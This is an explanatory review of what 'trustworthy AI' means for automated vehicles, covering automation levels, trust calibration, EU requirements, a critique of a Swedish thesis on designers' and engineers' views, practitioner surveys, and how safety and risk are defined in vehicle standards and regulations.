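# Trustworthy AI in automated vehicles: why developers from different disciplines disagree, and how they could reach a common view

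## What trustworthy AI means for a vehicle, and who has to agree on it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can do the whole driving task itself, at least under set conditions. It steers, brakes, accelerates, monitors the road and responds to what happens there. The hardware and software that do this make up its automated driving system (ADS). Trustworthy AI is a policy term for AI that meets a stated set of requirements, which usually include safety, robustness, transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. Because an ADS relies heavily on AI, developers and regulators now apply the term to vehicles too, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

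SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sets out the usual scale of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 system controls both, but the driver still has to watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If something goes wrong, the system has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on place or conditions. Systems at lower levels are limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds for which developers designed them. Automated vehicles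 are those at Levels 3 to 5.

An automation level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may park itself at Level 4 but need a driver's attention on the motorway. The level describes the role that the design gives the person, whatever the person does. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

Even the basic vocabulary is in dispute. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses "automated" for Level 3 and "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5. SAE objects to "autonomous", arguing that even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also doubt that Level 5 makes sense, since every system will have some limit on the conditions it can handle.

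### Where the AI sits, and who works on it

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, divide an ADS into layers. Localisation works out where the vehicle is and which way it is facing by matching sensor data against a detailed stored map. Perception finds nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and prediction estimates where each will go next. Planning uses all of this and the traffic rules to choose a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Alongside these layers, human-vehicle interaction uses screens, sounds and signals to inform people inside and outside the vehicle of what it is about to do, while system management watches for faults and records data. AI is used mainly in localisation, perception, planning and interaction, less in control, and only incidentally in system management.

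A mistake in one layer carries over into the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, planning won't account for them. Roadworks test this well because the stored map may not include them, so perception has to detect them, as Fernández Llorca and Gómez noted in 2021. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways. Three of its cars had entered a construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Localisation, perception and planning can each fail at a closure, and different specialists work on each.

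Machine learning engineers train the models for perception and prediction. Software and control engineers build them into a working vehicle, and safety engineers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Designers decide what passengers and pedestrians see and hear. Human factors experts, who study how people's abilities and limits affect their use of a system, advise on what a tired or distracted person will do with the vehicle. Lawyers and ethicists deal with duties, liability and whom the vehicle may expose to risk. Outside the company, public authorities approve the result. In the European Union they do this mainly through type-approval, which a vehicle model needs before it goes on sale. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles grants and restricts permits.

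### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose failure could harm them. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of those who build and run it, that justify such trust. People may trust a vehicle that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

Waymo is close to being a well-built system that people refuse to use. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Yet many people remain wary. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's home markets, between February and May 2026. Most doubted that driverless cars were safe, and only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary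 of Driverless Cars* (2026). In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Low use can also result from price or a small service area, and the doubts have some basis. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its past record may not show how safe its current cars are.

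The opposite case, in which people rely too much on a limited system, has a longer record. The US road safety regulator and the Dutch Safety Board have both linked crashes, some fatal, to drivers' overtrust in driving automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), by researchers from BMW and six European universities, uses an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) to explain how overtrust can develop. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant pages of the owner's manual, including the system's limits, and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell much. Limits that they had read about but never encountered on the road disappeared from their understanding of the system. Fifteen people on one route is little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible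 and worrying, because the better a system works, the fewer reminders its driver gets that it can fail.

For this reason psychologists aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in the situation at hand, rather than for as much trust as possible. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore also argues that kilometres are a poor measure of a driver's experience, and that the number of different situations met is a better one. A development team asked to "increase trust" has the wrong brief, or at best an incomplete one, because trust should also fall where the system is less capable.

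### One word in several professions

Psychologists treat trust as an attitude a person holds, and reliance as the behaviour that follows from it. Their evidence comes from questionnaires and from observing what people do.

Engineers treat trustworthiness as a set of system properties. *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (Hoppe, Hagemann et al., 2024) cites the German electrical engineering association VDE, which defines trustworthiness as a combination of ten properties: reliability, availability, maintainability, safety, security, privacy, usability, explainability, ethics and robustness. Most of these come from the older engineering idea of dependability and have methods developed over decades, but explainability and ethics do not. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, ties unacceptable risk to society's "moral concepts" but leaves open how a development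 team should apply them.

Computer scientists define trustworthiness even more narrowly, in terms of quantities they can compute for a model. In *Who Do We Trust When No One Is Driving?*, a lecture at the law faculty in Rijeka, Kunda (2025) lists the technical meanings of the word as robustness, calibration, differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person) and fairness metrics. For philosophy, she lists moral trustworthiness, the legitimacy of institutions, and autonomy. Philosophers commonly describe trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with respect to C. For an automated vehicle, it is not obvious who B is, since a passenger may be trusting the car, the company that runs it or the authority that approved it.

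Some words also have different meanings in different fields, which is harder to notice in a meeting than an unfamiliar term. Machine learning engineers call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, while psychologists use the word for a passenger whose trust matches what the system can do. In engineering, "integrity" means that the system and its data have not been improperly altered, but in the social science of trust it means that the other party keeps to principles one accepts. In security engineering, as Hoppe and colleagues note, a trusted system is one whose failure can break the security policy, whether or not anybody feels confident in it.

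### The European requirements, applied to vehicles

The broadest definition comes from law and policy. In its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. In July 2020 the group turned these requirements into a checklist for developers. Fernández Llorca and Gómez then applied the checklist to vehicles, in what they believed was the first such attempt.

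| Requirement | What the expert group asked for in general | What it involves for a vehicle, after Fernández Llorca and Gómez |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and can oversee the system | Passengers can have the vehicle stop; a backup driver gets a clear request to take over |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan | Defences against attacks on sensors and software; a tested way to reach a minimal risk condition |
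| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data and control over access to it | Removing the identity of passers-by from recordings without losing details that safety depends on |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, and explanations suited to the audience | Logs of what the ADS did; explanations for passengers and for people outside |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, and access for everyone | Equal safety for road users whatever their age, sex or skin tone; controls that disabled people can use |
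| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to society, including future generations | Effects on emissions, driving jobs and travel habits |
| Accountability | Audits and redress | Independent auditors; a way for crash victims to claim without having to analyse the software |

The two researchers list seventy criteria under these headings, twenty-two of them for technical robustness and safety. Some do not suit a car well. The general checklist includes a question about a stop button, but stopping in the fast lane does not make anyone safer, and engineers prefer to talk about reaching a minimal risk condition. The researchers applied the requirements to the whole vehicle rather than layer by layer because many of the criteria make sense only at that level, though they granted that narrower analyses might be a better first step. Development teams still have much to work out, since an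 engineer who works on prediction cannot tell from the heading "fairness" what the prediction software has to do.

The report is a qualitative analysis from 2021, before the EU's AI Act became law, and it describes several of the requirements as technically immature. *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a Joint Research Centre policy brief by the same two researchers, warns readers not to take "trustworthy" literally, because the word names a framework of principles, requirements and criteria. The warning is sensible, but it means that a vehicle could satisfy the framework even if nobody trusts it.

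### The trust gap

Hoppe and colleagues, most of them systems engineers at the German Aerospace Center, note that engineers have worked on technical trustworthiness for decades, yet the public remains unconvinced. In the 2022 surveys they cite, about half of 1,000 Germans would not use an automated vehicle or were unsure, and 85% of 1,107 Americans were fearful or unsure of the technology. After a review that started with more than 200 publications, Hoppe and colleagues conclude that engineering research often assumes that better technical properties will lead to more trust, without making clear how to test this assumption.

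Hoppe and colleagues use an account of trust from organisational research by Mayer and colleagues, in which people judge another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Engineers have good methods for ability. They can make a system follow norms, which is part of integrity, but choosing the norms lies outside their discipline. They have to work with ethics and law on benevolence, which concerns whether the vehicle's objectives match the passenger's. Hoppe and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented passenger whose car is driving through a street full of children and elderly people. Sensors register that the passenger is under stress. The car truthfully reports that it has identified no risk and is keeping to the speed limit, but the passenger stays just as stressed. Hoppe and colleagues propose that the car explain its behaviour, preferably in a dialogue where the passenger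 can ask for more caution and the car can either comply or explain why driving slower would not be safer.

The argument has weak points. Its examples are fictitious, and a meta-study that the review itself cites found that a vehicle's perceived capabilities matter most for trust, which suggests that engineers have been right to start with capabilities. Hoppe and colleagues also make a satisfying explanation a condition of trustworthiness. A safety engineer could fairly reply that the passenger's nervousness did not make the car in the example any less safe. It seems better to say that the passenger did not trust a trustworthy car. Still, the argument is right that test results give passengers no reason to change their minds if they never see them or cannot interpret them. Kunda makes a related point when she calls trust "experiential, not merely probabilistic", and the surveys of 2026 give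 little sign that the gap has closed.

### One team, one vehicle

Having several definitions of "trustworthy" is a bigger problem for a development team than for academic fields, because the team has to build one vehicle and each definition leads to a different decision. In the case of the nervous passenger, four specialists can each use the word correctly by the standards of their own profession and still disagree. An engineer responsible for planning sees a car working within its limits and wants no change. A designer may want the car to slow down, or at least to give a better explanation. A human factors expert may object that a soothing message does little harm in a Level 4 taxi but could be dangerous in a Level 3 car, whose backup driver has to stay alert. A lawyer will want to know whether the company can defend the statement "no risk identified" after a crash.

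The requirements also conflict with one another. Investigators need detailed logs to find out why a vehicle acted as it did, but the people recorded in those logs have a claim to privacy. A car that always gives way protects pedestrians, but Fernández Llorca and Gómez warn that some pedestrians will exploit this once they know it, leaving the passengers worse off. Treating all road users equally may even require the car to behave differently towards a child and an adult at the same kerb, because they do not behave alike. The Joint Research Centre brief asks "Trustworthy AVs, for whom?" and answers that the interests of people inside and outside the vehicle sometimes conflict and call for compromise.

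When Fernández Llorca and colleagues brought together 21 academics from different disciplines to discuss testing, the experts first agreed on a common terminology and a list of the vehicle's layers. A smaller group could then take up cybersecurity, explainability, robustness and fairness as separate topics. A development team with a vehicle to deliver cannot keep these topics separate for long, because the planning software has to set a single speed for each stretch of road.

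## Finding out where designers and engineers disagree

Before a team can settle such conflicts, it has to know what its members disagree about. It is easy to guess wrong, usually by assuming that engineers care about the machine and designers care about people. For their bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI*, Larsson and Jönelid (2023) questioned both professions to learn how they differ over ethics when developing automated vehicles, and how teams could narrow the gap. The study is small and has serious faults, but it includes the questions and many of the answers, so readers can check the conclusions against them.

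### Six interviews

Larsson and Jönelid interviewed three designers and three engineers online in March and April 2023, for 28 minutes on average. They used "engineer" to mean someone who does back-end work, such as an AI programmer or a researcher on the technical side of AI. They used "designer" to mean user-experience researchers and interface designers, but also professors of informatics and system science. Most of the six were academics at Swedish universities.

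Engineer A had developed active systems for trucks, cars and race cars. Engineer B managed projects on embedded systems, and Engineer C led research on the context in which AI systems operate. Designer A worked on human-centred digital innovation. Designer B specialised in the digital transformation of rural areas and in e-government, and Designer C worked on user experience at a transport company. Larsson and Jönelid assigned each person to a group after hearing what they worked with.

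The interview guide had twelve questions, which the interviewers could skip or add to. Most dealt with ethics and collaboration in general. Two were about what would make people trust automated vehicles, one was about transparency and one was about safety risks. Larsson and Jönelid had already picked three "pillars" of trustworthy AI from the literature (transparency, reliability and safety), and they sorted the answers under these headings.

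They found that engineers and designers disagreed most about transparency. They report that engineers thought mainly of what developers need to see, and worried that explaining the car's decisions would overwhelm or distract the user. Designers considered transparency towards the user one of the most important ways to build trust. Both groups agreed that anything the car shows during a drive has to be simple.

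The engineers trusted a vehicle's reliability once it had passed the relevant tests, even if it was still a beta version. Engineer A expected the automotive industry's testing bodies and the press to flag anything wrong. The designers preferred to wait until many people had used the vehicle, though some would wait less for a manufacturer they knew, such as Volvo. Designer C would "maybe not just jump in and trust a car" and wanted about a year of driving on public roads first. Designer B would find it hard to sit in a car with nobody there to brake or swerve.

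Larsson and Jönelid saw the least difference on safety. Both groups rated it as highly important, which the two students attributed to good intentions, since nobody wants to see anyone hurt. They quote none of the six on this. Instead they cite Tesla's own safety report, which gives one accident every 0.5 million miles for the average American driver and one every 5 million for a Tesla on Autopilot. The comparison is unfair because the miles come from different kinds of driving, and an accident rate cannot show that two professions agree. It is also easy to agree that safety matters. The guide included a question about the biggest risks, but none of its questions required anyone to say how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it.

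### One word, several subjects

The quotations on transparency are the most useful part of the thesis, but they support its conclusion less well than Larsson and Jönelid suggest. They come from five of the six people, and those five talk about different things.

| Speaker | What the person was talking about | In their words |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Whether certification is enough for the user | "The end user does not need to know how it works" |
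| Engineer B | Sounds and symbols in the car that disturb people | "I just want the car to go forward" |
| Engineer C | Giving reasons, as opposed to showing code | "you can explain why things happen" |
| Designer A | Data that the car collects about its owner | "What are they finding out about my artifact" |
| Designer B | How well the public understands the technology | "a lot of people still don't understand the technology" |

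Engineer B complains about a car that pings for no clear reason, as many interface designers would. Designer A objects that a manufacturer takes data from a car without telling the person who pays for it, which would fall under privacy and data governance in the European requirements. Engineer B might resent that just as much, but no question in the guide raised it. Engineer C describes transparency as explanation, which is close to what the designers wanted and doesn't fit the claim that engineers neglect the user. Designer A and Engineer A both doubt that users find algorithms and statistics useful.

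Some real disagreement remains. Engineer A thinks certification is enough, while Designer B thinks people need to understand the technology, and teams following these views will build different products. But the wording of the question may have widened the gap. Larsson and Jönelid asked whether the driver should "always" be able to see why the car made a decision, so anyone who could think of one pointless message had a reason to say no. They also asked about "the driver" in discussions of Level 4, which they described as automation that still needs a human in some situations, such as bad weather or dirt roads. A passenger who may sleep needs much less information than someone who may have to take the wheel, and Engineer B was explicitly speaking as a passenger. Single words shouldn't be given too much weight here, since four of the six people's answers are translations from Swedish.

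The two groups also differ less on reliability than they first appear to. Engineer A relies on testing bodies and journalists, and the designers rely on Volvo's name, so people in both groups trust someone else to have checked. Designer C wanted a track record from the context in which the car would drive, which a safety engineer would take seriously as a request for evidence from the operational design domain. Larsson and Jönelid object that wide use may show popularity without showing reliability. That is a fair objection, but a year on the road can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

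Another problem with these answers is that Designer B's reluctance to ride concerns what Designer B would do as a customer. At work, a person can accept or reject a well-made test report regardless of how nervous or comfortable they feel in a driverless car.

### Where the "rationalistic" engineer comes from

Larsson and Jönelid reported that engineers lean towards a "rationalistic" view and tend to follow regulations or frameworks such as EU legislation, while designers start from the user and think more about wider consequences. They had expected people with long careers in industry to take a narrower view of ethics than recent graduates, but could not confirm this.

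The label comes from Auernhammer's *Human-centered AI* (2020), a design research paper. As Larsson and Jönelid summarise it, the rationalistic view of AI focuses on building computer systems that mimic human intelligence, while the design view treats AI as a tool for improving people's lives and focuses on how people and computers interact.

Neither view concerns obeying rules. The term "rationalistic" is older than Auernhammer's paper and began as a criticism. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) recounts how Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores used "the rationalistic tradition" for what they saw as the hidden assumptions of AI research in their day. These were that intelligence consists of formal operations such as search and inference, that acting means choosing between definite alternatives, and that communicating means transmitting information. An engineer can follow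 type-approval law without believing any of this.

Larsson and Jönelid also report that both designers and engineers typically rely on EU legislation, existing guidelines and the customer when ethical questions come up in projects. Both groups thought that there were already enough frameworks, and that schools or employers should teach the existing ones better. If so, rule-following does not separate the professions, which undercuts the contrast Larsson and Jönelid draw between them. Engineer A did call for traffic regulations that cover automated vehicles, but on the grounds that people would then trust the vehicles more, which is a concern about users.

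Auernhammer argued for a larger role for design research alongside technologists and policymakers, and complained that people often call AI "human-centered" without committing to a particular philosophy or approach. A designer who uses the phrase hasn't yet told the engineers anything they can build. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), a study of user-experience roles in teams that develop AI software, makes better use of the same pair of terms by treating them as goals that one team has to combine. In its example, a feature that picks out tasks from people's emails, designers help decide which data represent the users, what the model should automate and when a person should keep control, so they help shape the model as well as the interface. The terms are useful for sorting goals, but using them to sort colleagues mostly gives people a reason to stop listening.

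### How far the thesis can carry a conclusion

Larsson and Jönelid concede that the small sample may affect reliability. They argue that they can still generalise from the interviews because answers from people with similar backgrounds had begun to repeat. Repetition is a good reason to stop interviewing in a larger study, but here each group had only three members, each with a different specialism. The two students themselves call for more participants from more companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and those that used interviews had 27 participants on average.

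Comparing three designers with three engineers can establish little, because even a perfect split between them could be chance. Suppose profession makes no difference, and six people hold six different positions on a scale from "tell the user nothing" to "tell the user everything". There are 20 ways to label three of them designers and the other three engineers. In 2 of the 20, all the designers fall on one side and all the engineers on the other, so a perfect split will occur by chance one time in ten. With three independent topics, the chance of at least one perfect split is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The split in the thesis was less than perfect, given what Engineer C said about explanation.

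The groups also differed in more than profession. Engineer A had built systems for cars and trucks, whereas Designer B worked in rural digitalisation and e-government. If people who know vehicles well tend to trust tests more, the interviews would show a gap between engineers and designers even if profession itself made no difference.

The headings also overlap. Larsson and Jönelid define reliability as consistent performance with an emphasis on accountability, fairness and comprehensibility, and they describe a reliable car as one that operates safely. Under that definition, a comment like "I would trust it if I understood it" could go under any of the three.

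The weakest part is a chart that scores each group from 0 to 1 on transparency, reliability and safety. Scores of 0.8 and above count as high, 0.4 to 0.79 as medium and anything lower as low. Larsson and Jönelid present the scores as the importance each group attaches to a topic, but they also describe them as levels of knowledge and as a measure of how well end users understand the group's perspective. The guide contains no scoring question, and the thesis gives no method for deriving scores from the answers, so the numbers are best ignored.

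A more recent study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), documents where its scores come from. Researchers recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They used four questions to measure willingness to delegate data-science work to AI, including one about high-stakes tasks, and 28 others to measure expertise. They also reported how consistent the answers were within each set of questions (0.82 for delegation and 0.97 for expertise, where 1 is the maximum). Five designers are still too few to represent designers in general, and the study doesn't concern vehicles. But because it measured expertise separately, readers can ask whether expertise explains a person's answers better than job title does.

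The remaining part of the thesis is a hypothesis worth testing, namely that designers and engineers disagree less about which properties a vehicle should have than about who should benefit from them and what counts as proof.

### What larger surveys add

Surveys across professions have mostly dealt with AI in general. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers (counting lawyers as lawmakers) in 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. The respondents judged 21 ethical principles and 15 obstacles to putting them into practice.

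Khan and colleagues found that practitioners and lawmakers agreed more closely on the principles than on the obstacles. Both groups ranked transparency first among the principles and safety third or joint third. Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two groups put a list in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.819 for the principles and 0.628 for the obstacles. One of the larger differences was over the lack of monitoring bodies, which practitioners ranked second among the obstacles and lawmakers ranked fifth.

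However, the same respondents did not think that everyone meant the same thing. When asked how badly differing interpretations of principles would affect transparency, 50% answered "major" and 27% "catastrophic". Khan and colleagues suggest that practitioners may understand transparency technically, while people in law and policy have broader social concerns in mind. The Swedish interviews showed the same pattern with fewer people. A high correlation means that two groups ranked the words similarly, but they may still understand them differently.

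The details call for some caution because the two groups in the ranking tables add up to 81 people, not 99, and the difference isn't explained. Khan and colleagues also suggest that practitioners may know too little about fairness, since they ranked it seventh while lawmakers ranked it fifth. But a slightly larger share of practitioners endorsed fairness (39 of 52, or 75%) than of lawmakers (21 of 29, or 72%). It came lower on the practitioners' list only because they supported other principles even more.

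Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) took a first step towards agreed definitions in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts in several rounds to help them move towards a consensus. In the first round, experts from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence each named three challenges for the adoption of AI and three issues that affect trust in it. Doyle and colleagues sorted the resulting 248 concepts into 33 groups and published definitions for 22 terms.

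The list of 22 terms is useful, but it does not include safety or record a consensus. Doyle and colleagues wrote the definitions themselves from literature they found inconsistent, and left it to later rounds to establish how important and feasible the panel considered each item. They call the exact usage of "transparency" unclear, because writers use it interchangeably with "explainability" and "interpretability". They define reliability as a demonstrated capacity to do a task, judged from past performance at the same task. That is closer to Designer C's request for a track record in context than to Engineer A's faith in testing bodies, although the thesis presents reliability as the engineers' strength.

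Later studies have not settled which practitioners value which principles. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, published up to August 2025, only four compared how practitioners rank different principles. Practitioners valued privacy in all four, but their rankings of other principles differed. In two surveys from 2024 and 2025, they ranked fairness and transparency below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility, while in two earlier surveys they ranked both near the top. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to who took part and in what setting. Nobody has established that engineers in general rank transparency low, so a team has no good basis for assuming that its own engineers will.

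The better-supported finding is that people in different roles struggle to explain their work to each other. According to Deng and colleagues, many studies report that data scientists and software engineers lack training in explaining the results of fairness audits and interpretability tools to designers, managers and compliance staff. People with backgrounds in ethics, law and design struggle to turn principles into instructions that technical colleagues can carry out. From outside, these failures to communicate will look much like disagreement.

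Designers also cannot assume that they speak for the public. Jakesch and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the US, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners considered ethical values less important overall and leaned towards fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the public gave more weight to safety, privacy and performance. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, fairly criticises such surveys for revealing little about why people rank values as they do. Those reasons matter more to a team than the ranking, because colleagues can argue about them.

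### A diagnosis for one team

A team can find out in an afternoon where its members disagree, which it can't learn from a general survey. The procedure below is a suggestion based on the faults and findings above, and it has not been tested as a whole.

1. Fix the case. Name the vehicle, its automation level, its operational design domain and the person concerned, for example a passenger in a Level 4 taxi in one city. Otherwise one member will answer for a sleeping passenger and another for a backup driver.
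2. Choose two or three words that cause trouble, such as "transparent" or "reliable". Before any discussion, each member writes down what the word means for this vehicle, an example of the vehicle failing to live up to it, and the proof that would convince them that it won't fail in that way. They add their job and their experience with vehicles.
3. Lay the answers side by side, and compare people within each discipline as well as across disciplines.
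4. Ask each member whether they would accept the others' examples as failures, whatever word they would use for them.

The example of failure is the most informative part of an answer. People can recite a definition they have never had to apply, but an example shows what they are afraid of. Suppose a team asks about "transparent" and gets the following answers, the first two of which are based on the complaints of Engineer B and Designer A.

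| Who answers | Meaning | Example of failure | Proof they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | The car tells passengers only what they can use | A warning sounds and nobody on board knows what to do | A trial in which passengers respond correctly to every signal |
| Designer | Passengers know what the car records about them | The company passes on trip data without telling them | Passengers can say in their own words who gets the data, and an audit confirms it |
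| Safety engineer | Investigators can work out why the ADS acted as it did | After a crash, nobody can tell whether perception or planning went wrong | An outsider finds the cause of a staged fault from the logs |

If all three accept one another's examples as failures, they are using the word "transparency" for three separate demands, not disagreeing about transparency itself. They should name each demand separately, so that each can go to the people who can meet it. The logs may still conflict with passengers' privacy.

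Team members may agree on the meaning and the failure but want different proof, as when an engineer accepts test results for reliability and a designer asks for a year on the road. The team then has to discuss evidence rather than whether reliability matters. Members may also agree on all three answers and still want different things, because they rank a passenger's comfort and a pedestrian's safety differently. More explanation won't remove that conflict, so somebody with authority has to decide and write down why. If the answers divide by experience with vehicles instead of by job, the team should find out what the experienced members know that the others don't before attributing the disagreement to professional culture.

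Finally, the team should compare its answers with a decision it has already made, such as removing a warning or delaying a release. Deng and colleagues note that practitioners who endorse a value do not always prioritize it in their daily work. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work. If the engineer who asked for fewer warnings voted to keep all of them in the last release, the team should ask what worried the engineer at the time.

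## Agreeing what "safe" means

The designers and engineers in the Swedish interviews seemed to agree most about safety, but nobody asked them how much risk they would accept. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts who considered particular traffic situations also put safety first but described it in different ways. Some treated it as assessing risk from moment to moment, for example while overtaking. Others wanted to balance it against efficiency, and one called it a moral responsibility. These experts could all agree that safety comes first and still disagree about whether the car should pass a cyclist on a narrow road.

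In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) call "safety" and "risk" open signifiers, words with no precise everyday meaning, so each listener supplies one. They focus mainly on approval rules, where a regulator writes "safe" and an engineer has to work out what to build. Six of the seven researchers are control engineers in Braunschweig, and the seventh works at an institute of economics and law in Stuttgart.

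### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how vehicle standards adjust these terms. Philip Koopman is a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen teaches law at the University of Miami. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, counts only injury to people as harm. UL 4600, an American standard written for automated vehicles, uses the term "loss" instead, which also covers damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals.

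Safety can be defined absolutely, as freedom from all risk, or relatively, as freedom from risk that is too high. A relative definition needs a criterion for how much risk is acceptable. The usual engineering definition, the absence of unreasonable risk, is relative, but the only criterion ISO 26262 gives is society's "moral concepts".

Nolte and colleagues suspect that other professions and the public tend to use the absolute notion. The Cambridge Dictionary defines safety as not being in danger or at risk, and Ballantine's Law Dictionary defines "safe" as "out of harm's way", but dictionaries are weak evidence of what lawyers or passengers think. Not all engineers use only the relative notion. MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard of the US Department of Defense, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, but its working goal is acceptable risk,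 so engineers who follow it use both notions.

Only the relative notion of safety, under which developers reduce risk to a tolerable level, can guide the design of a vehicle that drives on public roads. Developers cannot remove all risk, because they cannot foresee every situation and some parts will fail. They could make the vehicle extremely cautious, but it would then hold up traffic and fail to take its passengers where they need to go. Nolte and colleagues therefore see safety and mobility as goals that developers have to balance.

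### How a hazard becomes an injury

Nolte and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian to explain the steps from hazard to harm. Any vehicle in public traffic could hit someone, but this hazard stays latent until the vehicle does something dangerous near a person. Suppose a defect or weakness in the ADS (the hazard source) makes the vehicle brake too late (hazardous behaviour). Late braking on an empty road harms no one, but with a pedestrian in front of the vehicle it becomes a hazardous event. Someone may still bring the event under control, for instance the pedestrian by jumping back. Otherwise, the vehicle hits the pedestrian and harm occurs.

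The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the hazard source shows itself, how much time the vehicle spends in situations where it matters, and how often somebody controls the event. Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. A fleet meets crossing pedestrians 2 million times in 100 million km. It brakes too late once in 100,000 encounters, which gives 20 hazardous events. In 80% of them the pedestrian gets out of the way, and the rest end in serious injury:

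2,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.2 = 4 serious injuries per 100 million km

Different members of a team can work on different factors. Machine learning engineers can make late braking rarer. Whoever sets the operational design domain can keep the fleet out of the streets with the most pedestrians. Designers can improve the vehicle's signals to people outside, so that more of them step back in time. The last factor needs particular care, because ISO 26262 was written for vehicles with a driver who could often control the event, and Koopman and Widen warn that it is hard to apply to a vehicle with nobody at the wheel.

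To estimate the risk of a whole ADS, a team multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure for each scenario in the operational design domain, then adds up the results, as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes. The accuracy of the total depends on how well the list of scenarios covers that domain.

The chain also separates two kinds of safety work that people outside engineering rarely tell apart. If the vehicle brakes late because a processor fails, the problem belongs to functional safety and ISO 26262. If it brakes late although nothing is broken, the problem belongs to the safety of the intended functionality and ISO 21448. The developers may never have specified what to do about a person pushing a bicycle across the road, which ISO 21448 calls a specification insufficiency, or the cameras may be unable to pick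 out dark clothing at night, which it calls a performance insufficiency. An engineer may therefore be right that the system has no faults even if the vehicle is dangerous.

Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 26262 for its implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it does exactly what its developers intended. They cite a US recall of a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, as its manufacturer had programmed it to do.

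### Four bodies of rules

Nolte and colleagues compared four sets of rules by asking whether each implies an absolute or a relative notion of safety, which sources of hazard it covers and which harms it considers. None of the four defines both safety and risk, so they based the comparison on how each text uses the words.

| Rules | Notion of safety | Comparison with human driving | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
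| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Relative: absence of unreasonable risk | A competent and careful driver | Types of harm; no link between the comparison and the operational design domain |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (Level 4) | Relative: absence of unreasonable risk | A competent and careful driver, within the operational design domain | Types of harm beyond injury |
| German AFGBV (mainly Level 4) | Absolute in some sections, relative in others | "As good as" in one place, "better than" in another | Which of its standards applies |
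| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Levels 3 to 5) | Relative: "an acceptably safe standard" | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | The content of the standard, which the Act leaves to later safety principles |

The UN and EU regulations are technical documents that engineers can mostly work with. Both allow for some remaining risk. UN Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which implies that others will happen. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to give priority to human life and to adapt the vehicle's behaviour to the flow of traffic, so Nolte and colleagues think it leaves room for trade-offs.

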